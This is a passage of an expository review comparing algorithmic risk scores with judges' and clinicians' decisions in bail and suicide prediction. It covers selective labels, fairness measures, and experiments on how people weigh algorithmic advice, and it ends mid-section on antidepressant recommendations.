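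Psychologists have also tried to measure what intuition contributes by splitting experts' judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition. According to Dawes and colleagues, these studies consistently found that only the weighted-sum part was related to outcomes. This is strong evidence that intuition about recorded facts doesn't improve predictions, but weaker evidence that private information doesn't, because the method requires the researcher to code everything the expert sees.

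Dawes and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the formula improves when the factors clinicians believe in are added to it. This is sensible for common factors such as family support or housing. It can't work for a true broken leg, which is too rare for any dataset to give it a reliable weight, so somebody still has to look out for such cases.

### What a bad swap costs

Suppose a tool would release 800 of 1,000 defendants and detain 200, and that 120 of the 800 would miss court or be arrested. A judge also releases 800, but 100 of them are people the tool would detain, whose average risk is 40%. In their place, she detains 100 people the tool would release, whose average risk is 15%.

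If her choices within each group are no better than random, she has swapped 15 expected cases of misconduct for 40. The expected total rises from 120 to 145, while the number of people in jail stays the same.

The swap reduces misconduct only if the people she releases misbehave less often than the people she detains would have. If she can pick out 100 high scorers whose true risk is 25% and 100 low scorers whose true risk is 30%, misconduct would fall by five cases. But if she chooses the high scorers just as well and detains low scorers at random, there would be ten more cases than if she had followed the tool. And if private information typically shifts a person's risk by about 5 points, as in the earlier example, few people will have a true risk 15 points away from their score.

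Angelova and colleagues use the same comparison to measure how well real judges override. They take the misconduct rate among the people a judge released and subtract the rate the tool would have produced if it had released the same share of people. A positive result means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate, which was true of about nine in ten judges in the city they studied. In the random swap, the judge's rate is 18.1% and the tool's is 15%, so her overrides raise the misconduct rate by 3.1 percentage points.

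### The outcomes nobody sees

Any court's records contain only half of the data needed for this calculation. Suppose that 28 of the 100 high scorers the judge released went on to misbehave. The tool predicted 40, so she chose well. Whether the swap reduced misbehavior overall also depends on the 100 low scorers she detained, and the records can't show how many of them would have misbehaved if released. If she picked them at random, about 15 would have, and the swap caused 13 extra cases. If she had noticed something the score didn't reflect and their true risk was 35%, the swap prevented seven.

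This is the selective labels problem, which the PSA's developers also faced. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, warn that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, similarly points out that researchers have to evaluate a new system with data collected under the existing system they want to improve.

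Researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that if judges detain people partly because of private information, the two groups differ in ways the score does not capture. The assumption treats the judge's private information as worthless, when the researcher is trying to find out whether it is.

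The comparison between judges and the tool depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which can't be observed. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none of them would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%. To narrow this range, they used the fact that cases were assigned to judges roughly at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges gave some indication of what those detained by strict judges would have done. Other researchers have run a trial that randomises whether the judge sees a score.

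Selective labels also limit what a judge can learn from her own decisions. She may well hear about it if someone she releases commits a robbery, but she never finds out when someone she detains would have caused no trouble. After twenty years on the bench, she may remember a dozen releases she regrets and not one detention, although she has probably made far more mistakes by detaining people. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a recent case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though nothing had made the new defendants more dangerous.

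Dawes and colleagues argue that formulas have an advantage because researchers can update them with systematic feedback, whereas few clinical psychologists check on their patients years later. This is true when the outcomes exist, but researchers, like judges, can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. A formula fitted only to released defendants would still lack that information even if it were updated every year.

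Defenders of expert judgement have sometimes used missing outcomes to excuse poor predictions. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, interviewers rated how likely prisoners were to reoffend. Among those released, the ratings were almost unrelated to what happened over the next year, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A defender could argue that the interviewers had correctly identified the worst risks, who stayed in prison and so dropped out of the comparison. Dawes and colleagues reply that nobody had produced any evidence for this. It also seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the board released about 85% of the prisoners, and interviewers with real insight should have been able to tell some of those apart.

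### When a correct warning looks false

In psychiatry, staff can often observe the outcome, but their own actions have changed it. A clinician who thinks a patient may become violent will watch him more closely or change his medication. If this prevents the violence, her prediction counts as a false positive. Dawes and colleagues call such predictions "self-negating". They discuss a study in which clinicians poorly predicted violence on a psychiatric ward, possibly because staff acted on the predictions.

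Dawes and colleagues object that people who offer this kind of explanation have to invent a different one for every study in which clinicians do worse, without data to support any of them. This is a fair reply to people who defend clinical judgement in general. But whenever a prediction leads to effective treatment, the treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely, which can make a good clinician look inaccurate.

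Suppose a suicide model flags 100 patients, and a clinician accepts 60 of the flags and dismisses 40. She chooses well, because without treatment 25% of the patients whose flags she accepted would attempt suicide, compared with 15% of the others. The first group then gets treatment that reduces their risk by 60%.

| | Patients | Attempts without treatment | Attempts on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag accepted, patient treated | 60 | 15 (25%) | 6 (10%) |
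| Flag dismissed, no treatment | 40 | 6 (15%) | 6 (15%) |

A researcher who looked only at the final column would conclude that the clinician had dismissed the wrong patients. The model would look bad too, because only 12 of the 100 people it flagged made an attempt, whereas 21 would have without treatment.

In one way this is harder to deal with than the missing outcomes in bail cases. A researcher can see that a jailed defendant's outcome is missing, but the hospital's table has no gaps, and nothing in it shows that the 10% would have been 25%.

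Clinicians can also draw the opposite lesson from their own cases. If a psychiatrist admits a patient who was never going to harm himself, he goes home safely a few weeks later. She may count the admission as a success, because the outcome looks the same as if it had saved his life.

### Disagreeing about the threshold

All of this concerns overrides that dispute the estimate of risk. Others dispute only the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will misbehave if released, *H* the harm if he does, and *D* the harm of detaining him. If detention would prevent the misconduct, it makes sense to detain him when *pH* is greater than *D*, or

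*p* > *D*/*H*

The right-hand side is the threshold. A county that sets it at 30% has implicitly decided that jailing one person is 30% as bad as one case of misconduct. A judge who thinks jail does more damage than that will want a higher threshold, and data about reoffending cannot show that she is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar point about ideology. Stricter judges would rather detain people unnecessarily than release someone who offends, and more lenient judges have the opposite preference.

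In the earlier example, suppose another judge accepts the tool's ranking but has a higher risk threshold for detention. She releases the 800 people the tool would release and also the 100 least risky people it would detain, whose average risk is 25%.

| | Released | Cases of misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 800 | 120 | 15.0% |
| Judge who swaps at random | 800 | 145 | 18.1% |
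| Judge with a higher threshold | 900 | 145 | 16.1% |

Each judge's overrides led to 25 more cases of misconduct. The judge who swapped at random achieved no benefit in exchange, while the lenient judge kept 100 more people out of jail. Some would think that justified the extra misconduct, and others would not. The method that Angelova and colleagues use gives the lenient judge a score of zero, because there would also have been 145 cases if the tool had released 900 people.

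It works less well when the harm of detention varies from person to person. For the 18-year-old in Cleveland, the threat of expulsion increased the harm of detention, *D*, but did not lower the predicted risk, *p*. A judge who often released people for such reasons would depart from the tool's ranking, and she might look bad at predicting even though she was not trying to predict. Recht's main criticism of Meehl's test is similar. Judges and doctors often consider benefits that the scoring leaves out, and once everyone has agreed to judge decisions by average accuracy, the formula is almost certain to score better.

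Whether a judge may override a score for reasons other than risk depends on the law. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who repeatedly releases riskier people than the tool would recommend releasing is either predicting badly or pursuing aims the law excludes. In sentencing, where punishment and deterrence also count, the same pattern might be proper. A psychiatrist deciding whether to admit someone against his will also has more to consider than risk. She may agree that a patient has a 10% chance of attempting suicide and still send him home, because she expects a locked ward to frighten him away from treatment.

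These reasons justify an override only if they are the actual reasons for it. A judge who says she released a man because he seemed sincere has predicted that he will come back to court, and it is fair to check how often the men who seem sincere to her do come back.

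## How accurate the scores, the judges and the clinicians are

Most comparisons of scores with people use past cases to check whose predictions or decisions better matched what happened. The scores usually do better, though sometimes only slightly. Both models and clinicians fail to identify about half of the patients who later die by suicide.

### Court tools

The six pretrial tools mentioned earlier had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of nine sentencing tools, whose AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82. A tool with an AUC of 0.42 ranks people slightly worse than a coin toss, but small studies often produce extreme results by chance. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries gave averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

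If the scores have an AUC of 0.70, a judge who trusted them would consider the wrong defendant riskier in three of every ten pairs in which only one will reoffend. She could correct many errors if she could tell which pairs the scores had ranked wrongly.

Most of these studies counted a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so their results depend partly on where the police looked for crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts record directly. They also think the evidence is too weak to show which tool predicts best, or how well any tool would work in a new place.

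### Lay people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave only the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

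Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which collects 137. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. This may be fair, but it does not explain why a formula using two facts did nearly as well.

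In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and never about the people they detain. The descriptions were also short and contained almost no irrelevant information.

To test this, Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Only some participants got feedback. The researchers asked some participants to predict whether the same Florida defendants would have any new arrest, which was common, and asked others to predict a new arrest for a violent crime, which was uncommon. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

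| Outcome | Share of defendants | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| New violent arrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The top row reproduces the original result. In the bottom row, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS, mainly because they predicted too many violent arrests. The instructions repeatedly told participants how rare such arrests were, but only those who also received feedback on outcomes learned to predict fewer.

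COMPAS's 89% accuracy in the bottom row is not impressive either, because predicting that no defendant would be arrested for violence would have been right just as often. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and formulas ranked offenders by risk.

The researchers used two further groups of offenders, whose records included ten more risk factors, including employment, education and drug use. When participants saw only a few basic facts, they ranked offenders about as well as the formulas did. The extra facts improved the formulas' rankings but barely improved the participants'. In one group, 9% of offenders returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with about 50% expected from picking half the group at random. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a widely used tool, contained 74%, and the half rated riskiest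 by the researchers' own formula contained 80%.

Lin and colleagues had expected the extra facts to confuse people, but people did about as well with them as without them. They fell behind because they didn't know how to use the extra facts. This counts against the idea that a judge improves on a score because she knows more, but it doesn't refute it. The LSI-R also used every extra fact, and none of the descriptions included something unusual and important that the score would miss.

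Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argues that the feedback was a rough substitute for the knowledge of people that judges and parole boards build up over years and online volunteers lack. But the volunteers learned the outcome of every case within seconds, while judges mostly hear about the releases that went wrong. If anything, hearing mostly about bad outcomes should teach judges to overestimate risk, as participants without feedback did.

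Dressel's other reply is harder to answer. She points out that COMPAS is about 65% accurate and the LSI-R about 70%, which she considers too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks. A tool can be more accurate than untrained volunteers and still not be accurate enough for these decisions.

### Real judges against an algorithm

Experiments with volunteers are a poor guide to how judges perform, because judges have met the defendant and heard from both lawyers. To compare a score with real judges, researchers have to use the judges' decisions, which brings back the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in their review, partly avoided this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency, as Angelova and colleagues later did. Kleinberg's team studied bail in New York City, where the law required judges to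 consider only the risk of misconduct and cases were assigned to judges at random.

For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. Researchers can see which of the lenient judge's 90 later missed court. They have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and treat those ten as jailed, which leaves 80 released. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the ten additional people to jail better than the strict judge did. Researchers can't make this comparison for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for them.

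Their algorithm was a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees. In the simulations, it could cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. It also reduced racial disparities. The misconduct was mainly missed court dates, though the study calls it crime. These percentages are the best results the simulations produced, and a court would probably gain less.

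The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. When stricter judges jailed more people, they took the extra defendants from across the risk ranking instead of starting with the riskiest. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were likely to release high-risk defendants arrested for something minor and to treat low-risk defendants facing a serious charge as dangerous.

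Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. It did better than the judges at reducing misconduct. This makes sense if judges weigh the facts reasonably well on average but are swayed in individual cases by things unrelated to risk. A model of their usual behaviour reproduces how they weigh the facts without those influences. If judges had mostly departed from their habits because of useful information that the model lacked, the model should have done worse than they did.

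A judge might still depart from the algorithm because she cares about something other than risk, even where the law requires her to consider only risk. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data while assuming much less about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The figure of about nine in ten from Angelova and colleagues measures something different, because a judge might do worse than an algorithm without counting towards Rambachan's 20% if some set of priorities could explain her decisions.

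Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's. Replacing only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes improved the results. Replacing every decision had mixed effects, depending on how one weighs jailing people against releasing people who misbehave. A court that wanted to override its judges selectively would first have to find out in which kinds of case they make systematic mistakes.

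Researchers built the algorithms in these studies with machine learning, and no court used them. The PSA is much simpler, so the New York results do not show that it would beat a judge. In Dane County, researchers compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' decisions, and the judges did better.

### How far a few facts explain a judge's decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants, although judges often say they weigh many things. If so few factors explain a judge's decisions, private information cannot be having much effect on them.

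Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail hearings for misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates there hear from a prosecutor and a public defender, then decide whether to recommend release on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front. The researchers looked for small decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts) that reproduced the decisions of each of 21 magistrates. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. Age, earlier warrants and certain types of charge mattered to most magistrates.

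These percentages make the trees look more accurate than they are. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the hearings, so a rule that always predicted refusal would be right most of the time. Manchanda and colleagues also left out the decisions that none of their good trees could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases.

Those leftover decisions bear most directly on whether judges can correct a score. The researchers read the files for a sample of them, and every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county or some detail of the case that the database did not contain. The last two are private information, and a human check ought to catch data errors. So the magistrates did use facts that a formula would have missed. The study did not look at what the defendants went on to do, so it is unknown whether the magistrates used those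 facts well.

The magistrates also used different rules from one another. Given similar cases, a magistrate reached the same decision as she had before 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Unless those two disagreed about how much risk to accept, at least one of them must have been misjudging young defendants, either by jailing people who were safe to release or by releasing people who weren't.

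### The dispute over race and COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County and found a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*).

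The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, defended the tool using a different measure, predictive parity. A tool has predictive parity if the people it labels high risk reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.

Both sides could be right, and the reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is rearrested, and PPV the positive predictive value. Then

false positive rate = sensitivity × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

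If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. For example, a tool might be used on two groups of 1,000 defendants and flag 60% of those who are later arrested in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that were right (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
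| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The tool would be fair by Northpointe's measure, because a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. It would be unfair by ProPublica's, because people who would not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Flagging another 160 people in group B who would not be rearrested would raise that group's false positive rate to 40%, but then only 39% of its flags would be right. Withdrawing 57% of group A's flags at random would lower that group's false positive rate to 17% and leave 60% of its remaining flags right, but the tool would then catch only 26% of future arrests in group A, compared with 60% in group B. Unless the groups have the same rearrest rate or the tool flags nobody wrongly, it can satisfy both measures only by catching a smaller share of future arrests in one group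 than in the other.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that the rearrest rate is suspect, since it counts arrests and nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. They also argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores, and that models of this type make the bias in the data worse. The arithmetic holds whatever outcome is used, but their objection weakens Northpointe's defence. If the police arrest members of group A for things they overlook in group B, a flag that is equally accurate about arrests in both groups is less accurate about crimes in group A.

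The evidence on other tools is mixed. In the review of pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, eleven studies generally found similar validity across racial groups, although three found lower validity for defendants of colour. The studies mostly tested for predictive parity, which would not have revealed the problem that ProPublica reported.

A judge cannot settle this by overriding scores, because she sees one defendant at a time and neither measure is visible in a single case. If she lowers Black defendants' scores to even out the false positives, their scores will understate how often the police arrest them. She may think that is right, but she is choosing which kind of fairness matters more, and another judge may make the opposite choice.

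### Suicide models

The meta-analysis of 53 studies described earlier, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reported sensitivities from 45% to 82%. The 82% came from case-control studies, which compare people who harmed themselves with people chosen because they did not. One Turkish study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Those two groups are much easier to tell apart than two patients on the same ward. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the pooled sensitivity was 45% or 46%, so the models missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves.

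The reviewers concluded that the models were no better than the older risk scales, which clinicians can score on paper. All 53 studies tested machine learning, so the reviewers compared the models with the scales indirectly, using earlier research on the scales. Only three of the studies had a low risk of bias, and weaknesses in the case-control studies made the models look better than they were.

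The reviewers also worked out how much a flag should change a clinician's mind. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying it by the odds before the flag gives the odds after it:

odds after flag = odds before flag × likelihood ratio

The models had likelihood ratios between about 6 and 10. If 2% of a group of patients will die by suicide within a year, the odds are 2 to 98. With a ratio of 10, the odds for a flagged patient become 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. The same ratio gives very different probabilities in groups where the outcome is much more or less common.

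| Event within one year | Before the flag | After the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The last row is less useful than it looks, because a year is a long time to keep someone under close watch. Clinicians would rather know the risk over the next few days or weeks, which is much lower, both for patients overall and for those the model flags. The reviewers therefore advise against using the models to decide who gets treatment. They would assess the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and provide proven follow-up care.

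Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* that models look imprecise partly because researchers set the threshold too low. Using records from Maryland hospitals, they flagged only the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, and 96% of those flagged had died by suicide. That group still included 47% of the suicides.

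That would be an extraordinary result, but there is some reason to doubt that the model would do as well on a ward. Its task was to separate people who had died from people who were alive. When the same researchers used it to separate suicides from other deaths, its average precision fell from 0.67 to 0.25, even though suicides made up a far larger share of that group. Perhaps the model had partly learned to recognise the records of people who were dying or already dead, which would not help a clinician prevent suicide. Kitchen and colleagues say the models need testing on new data and in randomised trials.

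*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) ran a model live on the records of 77,973 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and tracked who attempted suicide. Running it live made the test fairer, because the model could not use anything recorded later. The AUC was 0.84 across the whole health system but only 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients. This gap is not surprising, because across a hospital a model can score well by ranking psychiatric patients above people with broken wrists. On a psychiatric ward, nearly everyone has the diagnoses the model relies on, so those diagnoses do little to distinguish one patient from another, and staff already know about them.

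### Clinicians

Clinicians are not very accurate either. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, meta-analyses show that nearly half of the patients who died by suicide had been classed as low risk. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) conclude in *Suicide risk assessment* that neither clinical judgement nor AI predicts suicidal behaviour accurately enough.

Bentley and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, made the largest direct comparison, which Nonacs (2025) describes in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*. In their study, 2,577 clinicians assessed 89,957 patients. The clinicians asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and past behaviour, then rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers checked which patients came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt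 within 90 days. They also used a machine-learning model to make a separate prediction from the 87 items the clinicians had recorded.

| Where the assessment took place | Attempts within 90 days | Clinicians' AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The clinicians were weakest in the emergency department, where attempts were most common and clinicians often have to decide quickly whether to admit someone. The model used only what the clinicians had learned by talking to patients, but it still ranked the patients better than they did. Like Lin's volunteers, the clinicians had the facts but combined them less well than a formula did.

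The gap between the model and the clinicians is probably smaller than it appears in the table. A clinician who has only four ratings to choose from must give thousands of patients the same one, which lowers her AUC, whereas a model can separate those patients by fractions of a percentage point. Successful treatment also lowers her measured accuracy, because it makes a correct warning look false. The model was trained on outcomes that already included the effects of treatment, so its predictions could account for them.

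Formulas have a longer record in predicting violence. Lin and colleagues note that Aegisdottir and colleagues, in a meta-analysis, called statistical methods "clearly superior" to clinicians at predicting violence and other crime. Lin and colleagues add that clinicians who follow a structured method consistently do better than those who rely on unaided judgement. The violence tools' average AUC of 0.72 is still far from perfect, and a psychiatrist who restrained every patient with a high score would restrain many who would not have hurt anyone.

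### Letting a computer combine the two

Clinicians may know things that health records miss, even if they are worse at ranking patients overall. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, tested this in 120,398 patient encounters by combining a model based on health records with patients' answers to a standard set of questions about suicide. The combination predicted attempts better than either did alone. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, a study of 1,818 emergency patients, found that a short questionnaire predicted attempts better when researchers added health records, clinicians' assessments or both.

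This is good evidence that a conversation with a patient adds something to a score. But a computer combined the two, using weights learned from thousands of outcomes. A psychiatrist who sees a flag has to combine them in her head, without such weights. She could end up less accurate than the model alone if she gives her own impression too much influence, and she loses what the conversation could add if she gives it none.

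The New York simulations also don't show how judges would have used the scores, because the judges there never saw Kleinberg's algorithm. A judge about to release a high-risk man because his charge was minor might change her mind on seeing his score, or she might decide that the score didn't account for how minor the charge was and release him anyway.

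## Experiments with written cases: how people respond to right and wrong advice

Researchers study how people use a score they are shown by giving them written cases, either invented or taken from real files with the names removed. They add advice to some of the cases. Because they know the right answer, or have asked experts to agree on one, they can tell which advice is wrong. They can also give wrong advice on purpose, which a court could not do in a real defendant's case.

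Experiments with written cases can measure how much advice changes people's judgments, and whether right advice changes them more than wrong advice. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, say a quarter of the time, is responding to the advice but not checking it.

### Advice after a first prediction

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) gave 50 of the Florida cases that Dressel and Farid had used to 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury. For each case, participants read a short description of the defendant and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers had built the program, which was about as accurate as COMPAS, and participants knew that it was right for 68% of defendants.

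Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because in 3,692 cases they had already given the same answer as the program. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. In the other 50 changes, participants who had agreed with the program switched away from its answer.

Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Had they adopted every piece of advice, it would have been 68%.

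The same figures allow a rough test of whether participants could tell good advice from bad. The program was right 68% of the time and the participants 60.2%, so the program must have been right in about 930 of the 1,458 disagreements, or 64%. If participants had chosen at random the 340 cases in which they switched to the program's answer, and the 50 in which they abandoned an answer they shared with it, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.4 percentage points. The actual rise was the same, so on average they were no better than chance at choosing which advice to accept.

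Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also reported that participants were more likely to change their minds when the program predicted no new crime. The researchers had expected this, because people brought up with the presumption of innocence might find lenient advice easier to accept. But participants initially disagreed with lenient advice far more often, so they had more answers to change.

| Program's prediction | Disagreements before advice | Disagreements after advice | Fall |
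|---|---|---|---|
| No new crime | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |
| New crime | 309 | 229 | 26% |

Among people who disagreed with the program, harsh advice was if anything the more persuasive.

Participants whose first answer matched the program's were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, than those whose answer differed. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since participants were right about 70% of the time when they agreed with the program and only 36% of the time when they disagreed.

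In two follow-up studies, the researchers tried to make the advice more influential. Telling participants after every case what the defendant had gone on to do made no visible difference, and neither did starting with mostly right or mostly wrong advice. But each version had only 20 participants, so the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

Paying people for correct predictions did not make them change their answers more often either, but paying them to agree with the program did, and they then changed about 14% to 16% of their predictions. In the stricter version, a participant earned 10p whenever she agreed with the program, whether it was right or wrong. If she disagreed, she earned 20p for being right and lost 50p for being wrong, so she had to be at least 86% sure of her answer to expect to earn more by disagreeing. This group reached 64.5% accuracy, the highest of any group.

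The penalty helped because the program was better than the people using it. A psychiatrist who expects to have to justify her decision only when she overrides the model is under similar pressure, which would do harm in cases where she is right and the model is wrong.

Another group lost 50p each time they failed to predict a new crime, but only 10p each time they wrongly predicted one. A judge who fears bad press if a released defendant reoffends has much the same incentive. Even before seeing any advice, this group was 10.9 percentage points more likely to predict that a defendant would reoffend. Their final accuracy was 58.4%.

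### A score beside the description

The gain in accuracy was small but real, and a larger experiment found a bigger one. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and showed each one descriptions of 25 defendants, drawn from 500 real people whom courts had released before trial. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, in steps of 10 percentage points, and earned more for better estimates. 304 participants also saw a risk score from a machine-learning model with each description, while the other 250 saw only the descriptions.

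| | Average squared error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.244 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.214 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.193 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but they still did worse than the model alone, closing about 59% of the gap between it and the unaided group. They also probably did no better than someone who ignored the descriptions and answered 30% every time. About 30% of released defendants in the larger dataset that the cases came from missed court or were rearrested, so if the 500 cases were typical, that constant answer would have had an error of 0.21.

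Green and Chen measured how much weight people gave the score by comparing the two groups' average predictions for each defendant:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *c* is the average prediction without the score, *t* is the average with it, and *r* is the score. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

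This looks very different from the 7.6% in the earlier experiment, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effect of advice in such laboratory studies as modest. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. A participant who would have predicted 20% but answers 32% after seeing a score of 40% has moved most of the way to the score. If the researchers had asked her for a yes or no, she would have answered no with or without the score, and they would have recorded no effect. Green and Chen's participants also saw the score before giving any answer, so they had no earlier prediction to defend.

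They were bad at judging when the score deserved this weight. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, although 25 cases is a small sample for judging any tool. Among the 156 people who explained how they had used the score, the ten who copied it did best and the nine who ignored it did worst.

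*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second set of experiments, in which Green and Chen varied how they presented the score and added a task about loan applications. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without a score, but no version led them to rely on the score more when it was performing better.

### How advice can widen a racial gap

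The descriptions in *Disparate Interactions* gave each defendant's race, which the model did not use. When the model's score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it had almost the same influence for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so people were more willing to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants.

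The effect on the predictions themselves was small. In these cases the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. That gap was statistically significant when the researchers counted every prediction separately, but not when they compared one average per defendant. Counting every prediction is the less cautious test because many of the predictions were about the same defendants.

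Green and Chen found a larger gap in how people departed from the score:

| Participant's prediction | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |

The defendant's race did not have a significant effect on these departures once the researchers controlled for age, charge and record. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. The model had already used these facts to produce the score, so participants were counting them twice.

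Real judges could easily make this mistake. A judge who reads a long criminal record, sees a high score and then raises her estimate because of the record has counted the record twice, though she may believe she is exercising independent judgement. In a court where one racial group has longer records, this habit would widen the gap between groups even if no judge thought about race.

### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

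In the experiments on psychiatric care, researchers deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Choosing a drug differs from estimating a risk, but the clinicians were in a similar position because they had the facts, a machine's recommendation and the final say.

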